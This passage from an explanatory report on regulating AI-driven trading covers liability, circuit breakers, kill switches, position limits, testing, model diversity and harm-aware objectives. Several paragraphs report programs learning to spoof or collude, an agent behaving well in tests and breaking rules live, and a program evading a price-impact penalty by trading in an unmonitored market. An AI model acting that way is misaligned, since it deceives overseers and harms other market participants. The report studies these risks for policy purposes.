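| EU Market Abuse Regulation, fines | None | Firm possibly liable | Firm possibly liable, perhaps for a larger fine |
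| Rules on trading controls and supervision | Usually none | Liable if controls were poor | Probably liable |

Rules on trading controls and supervision may matter most in practice. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for inadequate controls on its market access, without having to show that anyone intended the accident. The CFTC can likewise punish the firms it registers for failing to supervise their trading. The owner of a trading program would also be in a much worse position after a first warning. If an exchange tells her that the program appears to be spoofing and she leaves it running, she can hardly claim she didn't know.

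The law is harder to apply to the software's supplier. A company that sells the same program to 30 funds may place no orders itself, and each fund can say that it relied on the supplier's tests.

These rules do little about two of the mechanisms described earlier. Competition law in both the US and the EU generally requires an agreement or other coordination between firms, so programs that separately learn to hold back from competing may break no law. It also isn't illegal for many firms to sell the same asset at the same time, each for its own reasons.

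### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

A circuit breaker halts trading after a sharp price move, which can interrupt a chain of forced sales and give buyers time to arrive, as the five-second pause did in the Flash Crash. Circuit breakers do not address slow harms, such as a market maker that always charges too much.

The main objection to circuit breakers is that traders may rush to sell before a halt traps them. Suppose a share has fallen from $100 to $94, and trading will stop at $93. An investor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the price will recover to $96. If it falls instead, she could normally sell at $92, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 92 = $94.40 on average. That is more than the $94 she would get now, so she keeps the share. With a circuit breaker, she could not sell in a falling market until trading resumed, perhaps at $88. Waiting is then worth $92.80, so she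 sells now, which makes a halt more likely. A learning program that had been trapped a few times in training would learn to do the same.

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The authorities then suspended the rule. Bad economic news and fears that large shareholders would soon be free to sell also contributed to the falls. But the two limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had a strong reason to do so quickly, before the market closed for the day.

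Trading halts have worked better in the US, where the first limit is a 7 per cent fall and the second 13 per cent. Trading stopped four times in March 2020, and the market never reached the second limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. In a 2003 study of Taiwan, which limited how far a share price could move in a day, David Cho and colleagues found that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. The rush to sell is therefore a real risk, but its size depends on how the limits are designed.

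Halts can also cause trouble when they affect only some of the assets that people trade together. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders who normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it owns could not do so when trading in either was halted, and some funds sold for far less than the shares they owned were worth.

### Kill switches

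A kill switch cancels a program's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. The switch is a good defence against a malfunction like Knight's if somebody notices the fault. It is less useful against the bond program, whose owner sees only healthy profits.

Breeden has raised the idea of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if "faulty AI models" caused a meltdown. But programs did damage in the crashes described earlier without being faulty, so a switch designed for faults might be used too late. Switching off market makers would also remove their buy orders just when sellers need them. A regulator that could stop only some programs would have to know which were absorbing the selling and which were adding to it.

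### Position limits and auctions

Position limits reduce what a trader can gain by moving a price. In September 2025 SEBI announced that no trader's net position in index options could exceed ₹50 billion during the day. A trader with a position of that size would need the index to fall by 1.2 per cent, instead of 0.2 per cent, to cover the loss of ₹0.6 billion on shares and futures. SEBI can enforce the limit without proving the trader's intent.

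A limit on position size fails if a trader can spread a position over several companies that the regulator doesn't know are connected. It also fails if ten separate programs learn the same strategy and each stays just below the limit. A low limit can also hinder market makers, who sometimes need large positions to absorb other people's orders.

Periodic auctions, which Cramton and colleagues proposed to end the race for speed, would also defeat Coscia's trick if the exchange kept orders secret until each auction, because other traders wouldn't see the decoys. But auctions don't stop traders from using market power, as the withholding of power plants shows. They also wouldn't prevent correlated selling, since everyone could submit sell orders to the same auction.

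### Testing before use

EU rules require firms to test their trading algorithms and make sure the algorithms don't contribute to disorderly markets. Testing can reveal a malfunction or a learned strategy such as spoofing before the program trades with real money. However, firms usually test their programs without their rivals' programs. Programs that cause no problems when tested separately might learn to collude, or all sell at the same signal, when they trade in the same market.

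In Project Logos, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bundesbank address this gap by observing how LLM agents behave in a simulated market. Breeden said the aim was to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding. The partners can also use the simulation to study whether markets could withstand such agents, and which safeguards might help. A central bank can test many designs together, which a single firm cannot. But its agents may differ from those that firms use, and the simulation will be informative only if prices respond to orders roughly as they do in real markets.

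Breeden also mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests. An LLM agent that recognised a simulated market could follow every rule there and then break some of them in live trading. Firms would therefore have to keep monitoring an agent after it passed its tests.

### Varied models

In the earlier example of 100 traders, identical decisions produce a net order of 100 units. If the traders are divided equally among four models that decide independently, the typical net order falls to 50, and with 25 models it falls to 20. A regulator could encourage firms to use a wider mix of models by limiting how much trading depends on one supplier, or could at least find out which firms use which model.

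In November 2026, the Bank of England raised a related concern that advances in AI were tying the financial system together more closely through common technologies and providers, though it was thinking mainly of cyber attacks and breakdowns. Variety also helps less than the arithmetic implies, because separate models can still lead to the same trades, as they did in August 2007. A rule based on the number of suppliers would not have detected this. Forcing firms to avoid the most popular model could also push some towards a worse one.

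### Objectives that count harm

The most direct remedy is to change what the program tries to achieve. In the bond example, selling slowly would earn the program a higher reward than selling fast if just over 2 per cent of other traders' losses were deducted from its reward. Breeden has suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. In Byrd's experiment, a penalty for suspicious orders nearly eliminated spoofing, which shows that the approach can work in a simple case.

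The harm is hard to measure because the fund can't observe other traders' losses, and on most days there is no slump. The fund could instead penalise its program for moving prices, but traders with real news also move prices, which is how the news reaches everyone else. A program with that penalty might ignore news of a drought, or learn to trade in a related market where nobody was measuring its impact. A fund that adopted the penalty alone would also earn less than its rivals, so the practice would probably become common only if a rule required it.

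### Markets without a central exchange

Most of these limits depend on one institution being able to see the orders and stop the trading. Bonds and currencies mostly trade "over the counter", meaning that buyers and sellers deal directly with banks and other dealers, or on many competing platforms. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund, who spoke on the same panel as Breeden, warned in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in these markets. He also raised a potential concern that fast, automated trading may spread from the most liquid markets to less liquid ones, which may not have the same safeguards.

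A trading halt on one exchange seems to have worsened the pound's sudden fall in other markets on 7 October 2016. The pound lost about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading, then recovered most of this within minutes. A committee of central bankers at the BIS investigated and found no single cause. The Chicago exchange that trades currency futures had paused trading in the pound, but the much larger market between banks stayed open. Some dealers relied on the futures price to set their own quotes, and they withdrew when the pause made it unavailable, leaving even fewer buyers.

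Government bonds may be a bigger concern. The Bank of England reported in November that hedge funds in many countries were using borrowed money to follow similar strategies in these markets. When some funds reduced their borrowing, their sales appear to have helped push up the interest rate on French government debt. Other countries' bonds were little affected, and the Bank did not attribute the episode to AI. A circuit breaker on a share exchange would not have stopped it. Limits on borrowing would do more because they reduce the number of funds that have to sell, whether a person or a program chose the bonds.

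### The case for relying on existing rules

The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. There are good arguments for this position. A firm is responsible for its orders whether they come from a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network. The authorities can punish poor controls without proving intent, and in Europe they can do the same for misleading orders. Britain also requires financial firms to name senior managers for each part of the business, and regulators can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This is close to a negligence standard and would cover a manager who never checked how her program made money. Rules written for today's agents could soon be out of date, and no regulator has yet documented a real market crisis caused by a learning program.

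This case is strong for conduct that one firm can detect and stop, such as spoofing, but weaker for harm that arises from the combined actions of several firms. Fifty funds could each test their programs, keep good records and obey every limit, then all sell on the same afternoon. Their senior managers would all have taken reasonable steps, because none of them could see the other 49 funds' programs.

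In June, Breeden said that regulators must keep asking whether rules that apply regardless of technology are still enough, though she did not call for a new set. She noted that nobody had designed the current rules with autonomous agents in mind, and that firms might need better ways of deciding who is responsible for what an agent does. Adrian similarly thought that supervisors needed to understand a model well enough to judge its risks and controls, but not in every technical detail. He also warned that collusion between agents might be hard to detect, because their strategies could change quickly and supervisors might struggle to follow them in real time.

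International policy is at an early stage. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from the largest economies, began consulting on 10 June 2026 about sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The Board cannot make law, so any practices it recommends will bind firms only if national authorities adopt them.
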